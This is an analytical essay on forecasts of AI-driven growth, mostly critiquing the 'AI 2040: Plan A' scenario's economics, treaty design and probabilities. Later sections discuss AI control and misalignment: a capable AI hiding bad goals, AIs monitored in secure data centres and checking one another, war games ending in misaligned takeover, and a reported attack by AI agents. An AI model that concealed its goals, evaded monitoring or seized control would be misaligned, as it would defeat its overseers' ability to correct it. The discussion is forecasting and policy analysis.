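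They most often cited slow adoption as the reason. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity noticeably. They also mentioned ageing, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Their other forecasts fit this view. In the rapid scenario, they expect AI to assist with 24 percent of working hours in 2030 and 62 percent in 2050, and to use only 15 percent of the country's electricity in 2050.

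Those answers are hard to reconcile with robots that work in any factory as cheaply as people. A company that recovers the price of a robot within months has much more reason to hurry than one that had to rebuild its factory around electric motors. The economists may expect laws or customs to stop such a company from hurrying, or they may not have imagined robots that build robots, which the summary of the scenario doesn't mention.

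The forecasts also have ordinary survey problems. Karger and colleagues suspect that people stayed too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently. Most of the economists were describing a world they considered unlikely, and they were much less certain about it than their medians suggest. The typical economist gave a one in ten chance that growth would be 7 percent or more in the late 2040s. Growth of 7 percent is well above any forecast in the table but far below 30 percent.

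### A gap in the published forecasts

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth. Twelve are between 0.07 and 2.8 percentage points, and the other two are 18 and 30.

The lowest estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. He takes a finding that AI could affect about 20 percent of American tasks and assumes that companies will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. If AI saves 27 percent of labour costs on each, total labour costs fall by about 1.2 percent, which he converts into a productivity gain of at most 0.71 percent over the decade. That estimate is reasonable for AI that does so little, but it isn't a forecast about human-level AI.

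At the other end, the 30% figure is the growth rate that *GATE* projects by 2035. Its lead author, Ege Erdil, doesn't expect the United States to average that rate over the next ten years. The 18% figure comes from a model by Korinek and Suh in which AI takes over every task within 20 years.

Korinek also co-wrote the estimate of 2.8 points, with Baily and Brynjolfsson, which assumes that AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and speeds up innovation somewhat. His model with Suh includes weak links, since its elasticity is below 1, and still produces much faster growth once AI can do everything. The gap in Cunningham's list therefore seems to be between forecasts of partial and full automation. The estimates aren't strictly comparable, since some are for GDP and others for productivity, and they cover different countries and periods, but those differences are far too small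 to explain a jump from 2.8 to 18.

### Three separate disagreements

Forecasters who seem to disagree about growth may be disagreeing about whether full automation will happen, how fast it will spread, or what will follow after that.

Further automation matters most when AI can already do nearly everything. Under the weak-link formula with σ at 0.5, going from 90 to 99 percent of tasks raises the limit on output from ten times today's level to a hundred times. Two people who both expect AI to do "most" work could therefore have very different forecasts of output.

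How fast AI spreads determines whether a given gain takes five years or fifty. By 2030, people use AI for only 20 percent of the work it could do in Korinek and Jones's modest scenario, and for 60 percent in their extreme one. Goldman Sachs, whose estimate is also in Cunningham's collection, notes that productivity booms have usually begun about 20 years after a breakthrough, when about half of businesses had adopted the technology.

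The speed of growth after human-level AI depends on how much people reinvest, how quickly they can build, and which work they reserve for themselves. A forecaster could accept that machines will do every job and still expect slow growth if people spend the gains on consumption and leisure.

Cunningham thinks most of the dispute is about the first of these, the progress of AI. Karger and colleagues quote him as saying, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." If he is right, people who imagine the same AI should give similar growth forecasts, and the survey can be used to check this.

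Karger and colleagues break down the variation in the economists' growth forecasts for 2025–29. Disagreement over what would happen in a given scenario accounts for 16.1 percent, disagreement over how likely the scenarios are accounts for 0.3 percent, and nearly all the rest is each economist's own uncertainty. The results for 2045–49 are similar, so these economists disagree almost entirely about the economics of each scenario rather than its likelihood.

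However, the 0.3 percent is small partly because the economists expect rapid AI progress to add little growth. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of about 7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. Moving from 7 to 20 percent raises a typical economist's growth forecast by only about 0.1 percentage points, because that economist expects growth to be only about one point higher in the rapid scenario than in the others. If the economist expected 30 percent growth in the rapid scenario, the same change would add almost 4 points. Among people who believed in explosive growth, disagreement about AI could easily be the main source of disagreement about growth.

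The respondents may also have imagined different kinds of AI under the same label. Karger and colleagues found that those who departed from the scenario's wording mostly assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. The researchers doubt that this affected the results much. But an industrial boom needs robots, so respondents who assumed less capable ones than the scenario described were still disagreeing about AI.

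In a second survey, in August 2026, Korinek, Jones and their co-authors asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do by 2030 and how widely people would use it, then put the answers into their own model. In the median result, GDP is 8.6 percent higher by 2030 than it would be without AI, which implies growth of about 3.7 percent a year over 2025–29. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public directly about growth over the same years, the median answer was 2.4 percent. The surveys used different people and wording, but the gap suggests that people expect less growth than a standard economic model produces from broadly similar beliefs about AI.

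Cunningham's claim fits the published models fairly well, since their results differ mostly because they assume different amounts of automation, but it doesn't fit the forecasts in the March survey. Even the AI professionals expected growth of only 5.3 percent in the late 2040s after rapid AI progress, so forecasters who assume the same AI capabilities can still end up far below Binder's numbers. The survey can't show how much of the remaining gap comes from expectations of slow adoption and how much from expectations about growth after adoption, because its scenarios specify only what AI can do. To separate the two, someone would have to ask economists how fast output would grow in a country where robots already did all the factory work.

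## A worked case: the AI 2040 Plan A scenario

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project, describes an automated economy year by year. World output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, while an international agreement delays superintelligence until 2040. The project's six writers recommend the plan and predict this growth if governments follow it. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts, thinks readers can't easily tell the hopes from the forecasts. Astral Codex Ten helps separate them by explaining that the United States makes only good decisions in the scenario, while every other country acts in its own interest and cheats when it benefits from doing so.

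The project has revised the text since July 2026, so the numbers depend on the version. Astral Codex Ten and *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, describe the July text. Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) describes the text as it stood on 4 October. He wrote it with help from AI, but he lists the errors in his earlier version, which is some reason to trust his figures.

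### The plan in order

AI is the dominant issue in the American election of 2028, and in 2029 the president proposes that the United States and China slow AI development together. China accepts because its leaders also fear losing control of AI, and because they are behind and would benefit from a forced tie.

Neither government trusts the other, so the agreement starts with things that are easy to check. Chip makers and owners of large data centres declare what they have bought and sold, and each country sends inspectors to the other. By the end of the year, as Hamamoto describes it, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of its AI computing. That confidence is plausible because only a few factories make advanced chips and the largest data centres are hard to hide.

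Training of new models stops during that first year, but existing models keep running. Both sides install devices that would reveal any new training. According to the interview's summary, the first devices would cost under $10 billion, and each new data centre would cost 0.1 to 1 percent more. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the technology still needs one or two years of work.

Research restarts in 2030 under a capability ceiling that the two countries raise together. The work done in data centres that train AI is public, while the work done in those that serve customers stays private. Regulators push companies to improve AI mainly through bigger training runs, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't recall a published algorithm. Because research is public and progress is slow, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

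If the agreement collapsed, the two countries could race with far more computing power than they had before it. Each country therefore builds its new data centres where the other could destroy them without attacking its homeland, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia.

In the scenario, AI matches the top experts in every field in 2035, and the ceiling on AI capability stops rising. Kokotajlo imagines a billion AI researchers of roughly human ability, thinking 100 times as fast as people. Such systems are near the limit of what could be called human-level AI, and by the White House's reasoning they would already be superintelligent.

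AI-driven industry expands only in special economic zones that all parties monitor. The zones exist partly to keep any country from outgrowing its rivals. Astral Codex Ten calculates that if America grew 150 percent a year and China 100 percent, America would grow ninefold relative to China in ten years. Companies need permits for computing and robots under a cap-and-trade system, in which governments fix the number of permits and companies buy and sell them. The United States gets 35 percent of the computing and robots, China 20 percent and the rest of the world 45 percent.

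Permit fees pay for a citizen's dividend, a yearly payment to every American adult. In the October text, the dividend rises from $45,000 in 2032 to about $1 million in 2035, in 2025 dollars. In the July text, it starts at $25,000 in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. The share of Americans with jobs falls from 52 percent in 2033 to 17 percent in 2038, according to Hamamoto, while the figure in the July interview is 8 percent by 2036–37.

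By 2040 researchers trust the AIs enough for regulators to loosen the rules. Governments give the AIs final control over things such as nuclear weapons, while human leaders keep control of ordinary policy. People also begin to develop superintelligence carefully. Astral Codex Ten explains that the date is mostly for the sake of the story, and that if the AIs advised waiting until 2100, people should wait.

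### What the cap limits

In the July interview, GDP grows about 85 percent a year by 2032–33, whereas Hamamoto gives about 50 percent for 2032. Growth probably speeds up from 50 percent in 2032 to about 85 percent the year after. A revision probably doesn't explain the difference, because James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute was already objecting to 50 percent growth on 15 July.

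The 200-fold figure comes from a footnote that a reader quoted below the AI Futures Project's announcement. In the footnote, world GDP grows by "200x orders of magnitude", which must be a slip, since the next sentence puts the rise in the average person's real wealth at about 200-fold. According to the footnote, growth would be even faster without the limits on AI and robots.

The growth rate the cap allows is also unclear. In the interview's summary, the number of AIs doubles once or twice a year, which means up to fourfold growth, but countries also cap growth at one doubling a year. These figures are consistent if the annual limit is one doubling for the economy and fourfold growth for inputs such as computing and robots.

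The October text's computing figures, given in units of Nvidia's H100 AI chip, support this reading. When the agreement starts, 0.001 percent of the world's AI computing is about 2,800 H100s, so the total is about 280 million. By 2034 it is 60 billion, a rise of more than 200-fold in four or five years, or three- to fourfold a year. If computing could only double each year, it would have grown at most 32-fold in five years.

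### Could output grow 200-fold?

A 200-fold rise over ten years averages 70 percent growth a year, or a continuous rate of 0.53 per year. The table compares this with the physical estimates from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which include mining costs and construction lags.

| Case | Continuous rate | Growth over a year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical estimate, ordinary saving | 0.32 | 38% | 25-fold |
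| Plan A in 2032, October text | 0.41 | 50% | 58-fold |
| Plan A, average for the 2030s | 0.53 | 70% | 200-fold |
| Physical estimate, everything reinvested | 0.59 | 80% | 365-fold |
| Plan A by 2032–33, July interview | 0.62 | 85% | 470-fold |
| Plan A's cap on economic growth | 0.69 | 100% | 1,024-fold |

Growth starts slowly, so later years have to exceed the decade's average. Suppose world output grows 10 percent a year in 2030 and 2031, then 50 percent in 2032. To finish the decade at 200 times its starting level, it would have to grow 96 percent a year for the remaining seven years. Doubling in each of those years, the most the cap allows, would bring it to 232 times that level. Growth would therefore have to stay close to the legal limit every year from 2033 onwards.

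That later pace is a continuous rate of 0.67. Saving alone can't provide it, because the physical estimate of 0.59 already assumes that people reinvest everything, but better technology might. Under the Ramsey rule, with the same values as before, people who save an ordinary share would get growth of 0.67 if the maximum growth rate were about 1.1. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the maximum at between 1 and 2 for factories redesigned around robots. Just removing offices and other things that only human workers need would raise the maximum to 0.88, and ordinary saving would then give 0.52, almost exactly the average for the decade. AI at the level of good engineers could plausibly redesign factories around robots, but Plan A needs the new factories by about 2033.

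Energy is a bigger obstacle. If energy use rose in proportion to output, the world would use about 3,600 terawatts by 2040, or 60 percent of what solar panels covering all its land could supply. Most of the 200-fold rise in output would therefore have to come from much better energy efficiency or from goods that take little energy, rather than from building 200 times as many of today's factories. Real GDP could include much growth of this kind, such as better medicines and software, so a 200-fold rise isn't impossible.

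The computing figures raise the same problem sooner. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 60 billion of them would use about 42 terawatts, more than twice the world's present energy use. Chips ten times as efficient would still use more electricity than the whole world generates now. With realistic construction lags, industry needs about four years to double energy output. Under Plan A, an expansion starting in 2030 could therefore just about power the more efficient chips by 2034 if nearly all the new electricity went to them.

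thezvi quotes an early reviewer, Andy Masley, who has no firm view on the scenario's premises but was surprised how hard it was to find holes in what follows from them. For the growth rate in the later years, that seems about right. The early years are less convincing.

### A boom that starts too soon

In the October text, AI and robots do about 20 percent of all labour in 2032, measured by economic value, yet GDP grows 50 percent that year. In Korinek and Jones's extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of the work by 2030 and growth is 15.4 percent. The four-year estimate for doubling energy output assumes full automation from the first day, but Plan A's machines still do only 85 percent of labour in 2035.

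Robots could supply only part of the early growth. If the permits allowed 80 million robots worldwide in 2032, America's share would be 28 million. If each did $260,000 of work a year, they would produce about $7 trillion, roughly a quarter of today's American output. Even if all of them started work that year, they would account for only half of the 50 percent growth.

Such a cap might not limit anyone at first. Denain and Rivière consider production of 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible by the end of 2030. If production then doubled every year, 29 to 58 million would be in use by the end of 2032. Factory capacity would limit the number of robots, and permits would be cheap because they would outnumber the robots.

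Better use of existing factories is a more likely source of early growth, since it could perhaps double or triple their output if materials and electricity kept up. AI could also do more office work, where companies can add copies of the AI without building machines. If Binder is right that an AI able to do every remote job can also operate a robot, automation could spread from offices to factories fairly quickly, which would fit the jump from 20 to 85 percent of labour automated in three years.

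The boom could start two or three years later without changing much else in the plan. But the 200-fold figure would have to fall, because the cap leaves almost no room to make up the lost growth. If growth stayed at 10 percent a year until it reached 50 percent in 2034 instead of 2032, output would rise at most 70-fold by the end of the decade.

### What a permit costs and who gets the money

Suppose a robot permit costs $200,000. A robot body and its share of a server cost about $44,000 at the central estimates in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, so without a permit, a robot doing $260,000 of work a year pays for itself in two months. If the permit is a single payment, the total rises to $244,000 and the payback time to about 11 months. If the owner has to pay every year, $60,000 of the robot's yearly work is left, which covers the hardware in about nine months. Both calculations leave out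 electricity and repairs. Robots would be an excellent investment either way, so the price of the permit wouldn't hold back growth much, but the fixed number of permits would.

The price also reflects what buyers expect. If permits are scarce, a permanent permit for a machine that earns $260,000 a year should cost far more than $200,000, unless buyers expect that the value of robot work will soon collapse or that governments will soon issue many more permits. A price of $200,000 makes more sense for a yearly permit, because competition would push the price up until owners made only a normal profit. The permit would then cost 77 percent of the value of the robot's work.

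An annual fee of $200,000 on each of America's 28 million robots would raise $5.6 trillion, or about $21,000 for each of roughly 270 million adults. Funding the October dividend of $45,000 would also take a lot of revenue from computing permits.

The dividend is much harder to reconcile with the growth figures by 2035. Paying every adult $1 million a year would take $270 trillion, about nine times today's American output. If the economy grew 50 percent in 2032 from about $30 trillion and then doubled every year, it would produce $360 trillion in 2035, and three-quarters of that would go to the dividend. The July figure of $1.6 million would have exceeded total output. That comparison is rough because the project tied the July figure to the price of computing.

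A dividend that large conflicts with the growth rate. The permit fee only moves income from robot owners to citizens, so it uses up no steel or electricity. But if citizens spent the whole dividend, only a quarter of output would be left to invest, and even an economy that reinvests half its output takes about 20 months to double. To sustain the growth rate, Americans would have to save most of their dividends, or the government would have to invest the money for them in something like a sovereign wealth fund. Hamamoto reports that the project's writers are uncertain about their economic figures but confident that governments could build huge funds of this kind.

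Little of the money leaves America. Dividends in other countries average $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035, and AI 2040 Plan A presents these amounts as "a concession to political reality", not as fair. An American would receive more than 100 times as much as someone elsewhere, so the 200-fold rise in average wealth is a poor guide to how a typical person would live.

### Growth before alignment is solved

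The boom in Plan A begins in 2032, but the chapter "AI Alignment Is Now a Science" is set in 2038 and "Beginning to Trust AIs" in 2039. For about the first six years of the boom, Plan A is therefore a case where regulation works but alignment is unsolved.

During those years the plan relies mainly on keeping the AIs in secure data centres under constant monitoring. The AIs might also be similar enough to today's systems that current alignment methods would mostly work on them, but the plan doesn't depend on that. Astral Codex Ten adds that people would be ready to bargain with an AI that resisted instead of treating it purely as an enemy.

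Researchers would use the partly trusted AIs to make better ones. Kokotajlo says in the interview that the first aim is an honest and cooperative AI as good as a top human expert, though nobody can guarantee that it will be honest and cooperative in every situation. Huge numbers of these AIs would then work on methods that would still work for more capable systems, perhaps including some that people could prove safe. If they fail, the pause can continue indefinitely.

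Kokotajlo thinks a few months would be far too short for this work, because a capable AI with bad goals might hide them until it no longer had to. He doubts that human researchers alone could finish in ten years, but thinks a billion AIs working at 100 times human speed might finish in a few years.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom thezvi quotes, expects people and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the plan's best chance is to produce enough warning signs to persuade leaders to stop AI development altogether. The project replies that a complete halt would probably break down within a decade or so, and that the race would then resume with less alignment research done. Both views could be right, since a long pause helps only if people can tell good answers from bad ones.

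Fast growth also leaves little room for human checking. If people had to do a fixed share of all labour and everyone who works today became a checker, output could grow 200-fold only if that share were no more than 0.5 percent. In the plan, only about a quarter as many Americans have jobs by 2038 as today, which would lower the limit to around 0.1 percent. The plan might stay within that limit because AIs from different developers check one another, but growth would depend on these AI checkers being trustworthy years before anyone has solved alignment.

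### Political objections

Many readers doubt that either government would agree to any of this. Kyle Corbitt, in thezvi's collection of reactions, can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, particularly if America chose Canada because it is easy to attack. thezvi thinks getting Canada to accept them would be one of the easier parts of the plan, as long as the economics worked out.

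Kokotajlo replies in the interview with an example from the Second World War. The United States and the Soviet Union had been close to enemies, he says, yet their officials coordinated constantly while Soviet agents spied on the American nuclear programme. The example shows that two governments can work together without trust. But both countries were already at war with Germany, and an AI that might become dangerous is a much less obvious common enemy.

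In August the project suggested that America could instead regulate its own companies first and invite China to join later. Hamamoto summarises the argument that this would slow China too, because Chinese developers learn from American models and leaked algorithms. Domestic rules would be a more realistic start, but they couldn't replace the agreement, because a country that capped its own robots while its rival expanded freely would fall behind within a few years.

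One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why the American government wouldn't take over the AI companies. The reader argued that voters dislike the companies and that the Defense Production Act already gives the government wide powers over private industry. The reader added that leaders would have a reason to make a deal with China only if they believed superintelligence was coming and was dangerous, and that leaders who believed this wouldn't leave it in private hands.

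*AI 2040* also describes something close to a takeover in Plan B, where the government merges the main American developers into one project under the president and sabotages China's. *AI 2040* rates this much worse than Plan A because of the risk of war and the power it gives one person. In Plan A, public research and competition among many companies are meant to prevent such a concentration of power. That explains why a takeover would be undesirable, but not why a president would resist the temptation. State ownership wouldn't necessarily stop industrial growth, though foreign inspectors would probably find it harder to get into a government project with military uses.

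### Algorithms, computing and robot caps

Plan A depends on dangerous AI needing a lot of computing power. If somebody published an algorithm that could train such a system on a few hundred chips, inspectors would have to find machines that fit in an ordinary building. Critics say Plan A increases this risk by requiring researchers to publish their ideas.

The project partly accepts the danger, which is one reason it doesn't want the agreement to last for many decades. Astral Codex Ten reports the project's estimate that a country hiding 1.5 percent of its computing would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. The estimate assumes that no sudden advance makes hidden chips far more useful. Public research also makes looking for a breakthrough much less profitable, since a company couldn't keep its discovery to itself. This would discourage companies more than academics, who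 often publish for free.

Davidson's objection, which thezvi mentions, is that if the rules failed, companies could switch large amounts of new computing from ordinary work to AI research almost at once. The project answers with the threat to destroy any computing built since the agreement. Carrying out that threat would do more damage as industry grows. The 280 million H100s that existed at the start would be less than 0.5 percent of the 2034 total, and by 2035 machines do 85 percent of all labour. Destroying everything built since the agreement would therefore shut down most of the economy. No government would lightly risk that by breaking the agreement, but its rival might also hesitate to carry out the threat.

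Pethokoukis seriously doubted that any realistic scenario could include 50 percent growth in a year. Kokotajlo replies to such doubts that people imagine today's AI used more widely, when they should imagine AI as good as a top expert in every profession. That is a fair answer for the late 2030s, but it doesn't justify the figure for 2032, because Plan A's AI hasn't reached that level by then. thezvi finds the projections too optimistic but thinks the plan would still work with much slower growth. The dividend would be smaller, but more people would probably still have jobs.

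Robot caps may be the hardest part to negotiate, because countries would first have to agree on what counts as a robot. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, along with 81,000 four-legged robots, 570,000 robot arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots. If a treaty counted each of these as one robot, most of its permits would go to small machines, but if it counted only humanoids, a country could build unlimited robot arms. Counting the work that robots do would be fairer but much harder to verify.

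The shares would be just as contentious. China already makes far more of the machinery and materials needed for a robot economy than America does, but it would get 20 percent of the robots while America got 35 percent. China might accept a smaller share of computing because it is behind in that area, but it has much less reason to accept the same terms for robots.

Limits on computing could partly substitute for a robot cap, since robots need computing to do skilled jobs. By the central estimate, one server can control about 30 robots, so inspectors who knew the number of servers would have a rough limit on the number of capable robots. Better algorithms would weaken that limit every year. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the plan's writers, argues in remarks quoted by thezvi that even a partial version of the plan would be worthwhile, because verification and openness about research provide most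 of the benefit. A treaty without robot caps could still slow AI, but countries could build as many factories as they were able to, so the industrial arms race that the caps were meant to prevent could still happen.

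## Putting a probability on the scenario and choosing signs to watch

A scenario can have sound arithmetic and still be unlikely, because it requires several uncertain things to all happen. To estimate its probability, a forecaster puts the steps in order, estimates how likely each one is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies these probabilities.

The industrial scenario has four main steps:

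P(scenario) = P(*H*) × P(*R* | *H*) × P(*L* | *H*, *R*) × P(*G* | *H*, *R*, *L*)

The scenario requires that human-level AI arrives by a chosen date, that regulation holds AI near that level while letting people build factories, that researchers have solved alignment for those systems, and that industry then grows as fast as the scenario claims. To find the probability of the whole scenario, estimate the chance of each condition assuming the earlier ones hold, then multiply the four chances. With invented chances of 80, 15, 75 and 50 percent, the result is 4.5 percent.

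Some steps in a scenario include others. For example, a ceiling on AI has to take effect and then last. An agreement with a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year has only a 60 percent chance of surviving ten years, and at 10 percent a year the chance falls to 35 percent. Past agreements don't establish which rate is more realistic. Hamamoto repeats two precedents from Astral Codex Ten, the START nuclear treaties, which held for decades, and the Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years.

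### The odds that Plan A's writers give

The AI Futures Project's writers put the chance of Plan A "or something like it" at 5 to 20 percent, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Even if that happens, Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. Multiplying 5 to 20 percent by the remaining 85 percent gives about a 4 to 17 percent chance that something like Plan A happens and total catastrophe is avoided.

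That estimate does not account for whether growth would be as fast as the plan describes. If the chance of that were one in two, the estimate would fall to 2 to 9 percent. Growth of 30 percent a year should get a higher probability than Plan A's 200-fold rise in a decade.

Hamamoto checked the project's website on 4 October and found a lower range of 3 to 15 percent, from five of the six writers. This is probably an older estimate rather than a later downgrade. The same page listed Kokotajlo's estimate of the chance of an unrestrained race as 30 percent, and he had cut that to 20 by early August, according to the host of an interview with him on Lawfare, a website about law and national security. The 5 to 20 percent range may also be higher because it includes plans that only resemble Plan A.

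The website's estimates for what happens next are more pessimistic. The writers individually put the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI under Plan A at 70 to 81 percent. Combined with the lower range, these estimates leave about 2 to 12 percent. They also imply at least a 19 percent chance of a takeover, which is hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's 15 percent chance of total catastrophe unless he had a better-run version of the plan in mind or doesn't count every takeover as a total catastrophe.

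Eli Lifland, one of the five writers, compared Plan A with the alternatives. The middle columns show his estimates, in which he says he has little confidence, and the last column shows the range across all five writers.

| Plan | Time from AI that automates coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
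| B: sabotage of China | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company slows a little | 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

With realistic construction lags, energy output takes about four years to double for the first time. The time column therefore implies that AI could be far beyond human level before the industrial boom had properly begun under every plan except A.

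The general scenario could be more likely than Plan A, because AI might also stay near human level without a treaty if research gets harder. A forecaster who takes that possibility seriously should estimate each route separately and add the results. But the 4 to 17 percent is too high in one respect, because avoiding catastrophe is a weaker condition than solving alignment, and Plan A's boom starts years before its researchers solve alignment.

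### Regulation and alignment are not independent

The common shortcut of multiplying the estimated chance of good regulation by the estimated chance of solved alignment gives the wrong answer if the same political effort helps both, and the size of the error can be calculated from Lifland's figures.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of Plan A and a 90 percent chance of a race, and that success on alignment means avoiding a takeover. The chance of success is 72 percent under Plan A and 25 percent under a race, so the chance of getting both Plan A and success is 10 percent of 72 percent, or about 7 percent. Treating the two conditions as independent would mean multiplying the 10 percent chance of Plan A by the overall chance of success, which is about 30 percent (10 percent of 72 plus 90 percent of 25). That gives 3 percent, less than half the correct figure. Including the plans in between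 would narrow the gap but not close it.

In an earlier set of plans, Greenblatt (2025) makes alignment depend even more on political will. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent if there is strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, and at 75 percent if almost nobody makes a dedicated effort.

Regulation can also hurt alignment. Kokotajlo's team runs war games in which players act as governments, companies and AIs. In about two of these games, governments limited how much computing AI developers could use but couldn't see what they used it for. This left researchers with so little access to AI that alignment barely advanced in several years. Then a new administration lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. This is a reason to give alignment a lower chance under a limit on the total amount of computing than under one that targets particular uses.

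Bad news can make one of the two conditions more likely and the other less likely. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Kokotajlo raised his chance of Plan A from 15 to 18 percent, according to Lawfare's host. He also called the attack a worse example of misalignment than he had expected by now. If the attack also lowered the chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan A from 72 to 60 percent, the chance of getting Plan A and avoiding a takeover would stay at 10.8 percent.

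This is also a reason to be careful with Lifland's 72 percent, which assumes that governments attempt the plan from early 2029. Governments would probably do so only after incidents that seriously frightened them, and such incidents may be a sign that alignment is unusually hard.

### Why a detailed story feels likely

People tend to think an event is more probable when they can easily picture it. One version of this is the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate a combination of events as more likely than one of those events alone. An agreement between the United States and China to limit AI is at least as likely as the same agreement with Chinese data centres in Canada. But the second version sounds more thought through, so readers may find it easier to believe.

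In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the team wanted its story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, which is a lower standard than being likely. In *Plan A by AI 2040*, a LessWrong reviewer largely endorses the new plan's advice but expects its story to err as most science fiction does, by describing a world that is easier to understand than the real one.

Detail helps reveal how a plan fails. Kokotajlo calls this "scenario scrutiny" and compares it, in the Lawfare interview, to the Japanese navy's war games before the Battle of Midway. In one game, the officer playing the Americans had his fleet waiting to the north and wrecked the Japanese force. The planners dismissed the result because they assumed the Americans didn't know the Japanese were coming. The Americans did know, and the battle went much the same way. The game was no guide to how likely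 an ambush was, but it identified the assumption the planners most needed to check.

Kokotajlo's own games have the same limits. His team has run about 100, and the ten or so that began with the two governments informally agreed on something like Plan A went much better on average. But the share that ended well isn't a probability, because the person playing the AIs decides whether they are aligned.

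The exercises and the writing help identify the weakest steps. Kokotajlo thinks a major deal with China is unlikely, as is any rule that makes companies go much slower than they could. He thinks full openness about research is probably the least likely part of Plan A. If governments did adopt the plan, he thinks the most likely cause of failure would be regulators approving a dangerous AI by mistake, probably in the early years. His second worry is that the deal would collapse, perhaps over something unrelated to AI, such as a war over Taiwan.

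Astral Codex Ten reports another of Kokotajlo's justifications for Plan A, that it should be a minimum standard for other proposals. When a politician proposes a retraining programme or a ban on data centres, voters can ask where it leads and whether that outcome is at least as good as Plan A's. The plan can serve this purpose even if it has a 5 percent chance of happening.

### How the earlier forecast has done

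*AI 2027* has been public long enough to test. The AI Futures Project estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later put the figure closer to 75 percent. Hamamoto reports that the project's estimate was 70 to 90 percent by August 2026. In the story, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, two years and eight months after publication. At 70 to 90 percent of that pace, it would arrive roughly between March 2028 and January 2029. This conversion is rough because the story speeds up sharply once AI takes over research, and the estimates cover only the period before that.

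This is a good record for such a specific forecast, though the forecasters graded it themselves. thezvi calls *AI 2027* "remarkably accurate" so far and notes that Greenblatt came second among 413 entries in a 2025 contest for AI forecasters. Kokotajlo's dates have changed more than the grades suggest. When the team began writing, he gave advanced AI an even chance of arriving by 2027. He had changed that year to 2028 by publication, moved it to 2030 in late 2025, and has since returned to 2028.

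The record mostly supports the first step in the chain, the arrival of capable AI. It provides very little evidence about the later steps, because the predicted dates for a treaty, a robot boom and a year of 50 percent growth have not yet arrived. So far, Kokotajlo has been somewhat wrong about both politics and alignment. He finds governments more willing to confront AI companies than he had predicted, and alignment in a slightly worse state.

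### The rules in force in October 2026

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on what companies may train. An honest auditor could still be useful later, because a regulator enforcing such a limit would need people who already knew the companies well.

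Four days earlier, the United States had announced a regular dialogue with China on superintelligence and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the next exchange is due by November, but neither government had announced one by 7 October. These are the right two countries for a capability ceiling, but Plan A needs inspections, and so far they have agreed only to talk.

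The European Union has the strongest law. Its AI Act, as passed in 2024, gives the European Commission power from August 2026 to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models, and to have a dangerous model withdrawn from the European market. The Act places the heaviest duties on developers of the most capable models, so it is targeted in the way the scenarios require. But it doesn't limit how powerful a model a developer may train if the developer meets those duties. The EU has also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

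American state AI laws mostly require disclosure. New York's RAISE Act, for example, makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

None of these measures would hold AI at human level. The rules closest to those in the scenario are still only proposals. In August the AI Futures Project suggested several for the United States, which Hamamoto summarises. One would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Another would require them to reserve perhaps 70 percent of their computing for outside customers. Both would slow the feedback loop while leaving factories free to use AI. Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that, by some estimates, leading developers spend around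 half their computing on AI research. He said that cutting this to about 10 percent would slow the race significantly.

Some people in the industry want such rules. In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. But writing a binding limit is much harder than asking for one, and current evidence gives no reason to go above the writers' range for Plan A.

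### Signs that would change the estimate

A sign is useful if it is much more likely in worlds where the scenario happens than in worlds where it doesn't. When the sign appears, a forecaster multiplies the odds of the scenario by the ratio of those two likelihoods. Suppose the chance of a verified ceiling is 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, and American inspectors then enter Chinese data centres. If that is eight times as likely in worlds that go on to get the ceiling as in worlds that don't, the odds become 8 to 9 and the chance rises to 47 percent. Kokotajlo's move from 15 to 18 percent implies a ratio of only about 1.2.

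The thresholds in the table are judgments based on the scenario's arithmetic. Making more than 500,000 humanoid robots a year would mean that gearbox suppliers had started to expand. Machinery's share of output would have to rise 16-fold in the fastest-growing economy, so a doubling would be an early sign.

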